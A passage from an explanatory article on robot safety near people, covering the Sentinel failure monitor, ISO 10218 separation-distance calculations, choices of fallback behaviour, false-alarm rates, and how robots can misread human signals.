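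Sentinel has two parts. One uses the fact that chunked policies plan further ahead than they act. If a robot plans 16 actions, carries out eight and plans again, the two plans overlap by eight actions. A policy that is working well usually makes similar plans for the overlap, while one in difficulty may switch back and forth, for instance between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Because a policy can produce several reasonable plans for the same situation, the monitor samples many plans each time and measures the distance $D$ between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run:

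$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar{\pi}_{ik}, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k})$$

where $k$ is the number of actions the robot carries out before planning again, $j$ is the number of times it has done so, and $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the old and new plans for the overlap. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, set so that about 95% of known successful runs stay below it.

The other part detects when a robot acts consistently but still fails, for example by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. It uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, given the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit.

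| Test | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two simulated robots closing a box, with erratic failures | 100% | 13% |
| Simulated tasks, with mostly consistent failures | 93% | – |
| A real robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The chair result is encouraging but comes from only 20 runs. The true detection rate could be as low as 69%, and the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 45%.

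Monitors that checked only for unfamiliar situations did much worse. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, three of them raised an alarm in every run, including the 41% in which the robots succeeded. Near people, such a monitor might stop the robot for anyone who wears an unusual coat or uses a wheelchair.

Sentinel's tests varied the size and position of objects, but none involved a person who behaved unusually. If someone snatches a bowl away, a good policy should change its plan abruptly, and the monitor could mistake this for erratic behaviour. The limit on false alarms also applies only to runs like those used to set the threshold. If those runs came from a robot among calm adults, the monitor's false-alarm rate in a nursery school would be unknown.

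The monitor is also slow. In the chair test, the alarm came on average 9.6 seconds into the run, and the vision-language model took 14 seconds to answer a question. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 22 metres in that time. A monitor this slow can make a robot abandon a task that is going badly, but another system has to keep the robot's arm away from people.

### How much distance a robot needs

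In factories, this protection does not normally depend on understanding people. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One method it allows is speed-and-separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot slows as the person approaches and stops before they can reach it. It can start again when they have moved away. In simplified form, the distance it must keep is

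$$S = v_H\,(T_r + T_s) + d_R + C + Z$$

where $v_H$ is the person's speed, $T_r$ is the time the robot needs to react, $T_s$ is the time it needs to stop, and $d_R$ is how far it moves towards the person meanwhile. $C$ allows for a hand that reaches past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ for errors in the measured positions.

If the system does not measure how fast people move, the usual assumption is 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, and travels 0.1 metres in that time. Before the sensing margins $C$ and $Z$, it needs a distance of

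$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.74 \text{ metres}$$

For someone running at 4 metres a second, the distance is

$$4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.70 \text{ metres}$$

A robot that keeps 0.74 metres from a runner will still be moving when the runner reaches it. The standard's single walking speed is therefore also a model of human behaviour. It suits adults working in a factory better than a child who runs up for a hug or a visitor who flees from an alarm. The standard covers industrial robots, so designers who use its distances in a shopping centre also adopt its assumption about how fast people move.

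Lowering $\beta$ does not remove this assumption. In the drone experiment, the model allowed people to stand still or walk at about one metre a second, and the system adjusted that walking speed using a running average of recent measurements. When confidence was low, the system allowed for movement in more directions, but not for a sudden sprint.

A robot designed to allow for runners everywhere would stop far more often in a busy room, because a circle with a radius of 1.70 metres has more than five times the area of one with a radius of 0.74 metres. The robot could measure each person's speed and keep further away only from those who move fast, but it would still have to assume a minimum speed for everyone, because someone standing still can lunge forward within 0.4 seconds.

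Slowing the robot shortens the 0.74 metres in the example only a little, because the person covers 0.64 metres of it and the robot only 0.1. A slower robot stops sooner, which slightly reduces the person's share, but the main benefit is that any contact is gentler. The standard also allows power and force limiting, in which contact may happen but the robot must stay below limits on force and pressure. This protects people even when their behaviour was not predicted correctly, but only from physical injury, and a person who is afraid of the robot may find even a gentle bump distressing.

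### Choosing a fallback

Stopping is the most common fallback because it is simple and usually safe. But a stopped arm can still be in the way of someone's hand, so operators taught one pair of arms to retreat instead of pausing. A humanoid that cuts the power to its legs may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. In a fire, people may wait beside a guide robot that merely stops. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each task and test it with people, as they would the task itself.

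They also have to decide how sure the robot must be before it uses one. If a collision is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Near that threshold, 49 of 50 stops will be unnecessary. When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of runs, and a monitor detects every failure but also raises a false alarm in 13% of successful runs, as in the box test. In 1,000 runs, it raises 20 correct alarms and about 127 false ones.

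A robot that often stops because people don't behave as predicted may be safe but get little work done. People may also adapt in ways that reduce safety, such as ignoring its alarms or switching off the monitor. A graded response can help. If a person's behaviour differs slightly from the prediction, the robot could slow down and leave more room, which loses little time if the alarm is false. It could ask a question if the mismatch continues, and stop or retreat only if someone might get hurt.

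### When no alarm sounds

None of these methods reliably detects a familiar signal with an unfamiliar meaning, such as a hand raised to stop a robot that has learned to treat it as a greeting. Suppose the robot's model gives a raised hand a probability of 90% at this moment, and a model of random behaviour gives it 50%. If the robot is 90% confident in its model beforehand, its confidence rises to

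$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.94$$

The robot has misinterpreted the person and become more confident in that interpretation. A monitor that compares successive plans would not raise an alarm either, because the robot keeps planning to approach.

Bobu and colleagues observed a real case of this when they asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to the table, past a laptop, while keeping the coffee away from their own bodies. The robot's list included distance from the laptop but not distance from the person. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, so confidence fell when the robot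 considered all 12 together.

Giving a robot more possible explanations for a person's behaviour would not necessarily help, because a wrong one becomes more likely to fit. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem for flexible models. They recommend more, and more varied, input because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it. If the robot asks whether it should come closer and the person is too frightened to answer, the robot should treat the silence as a no.
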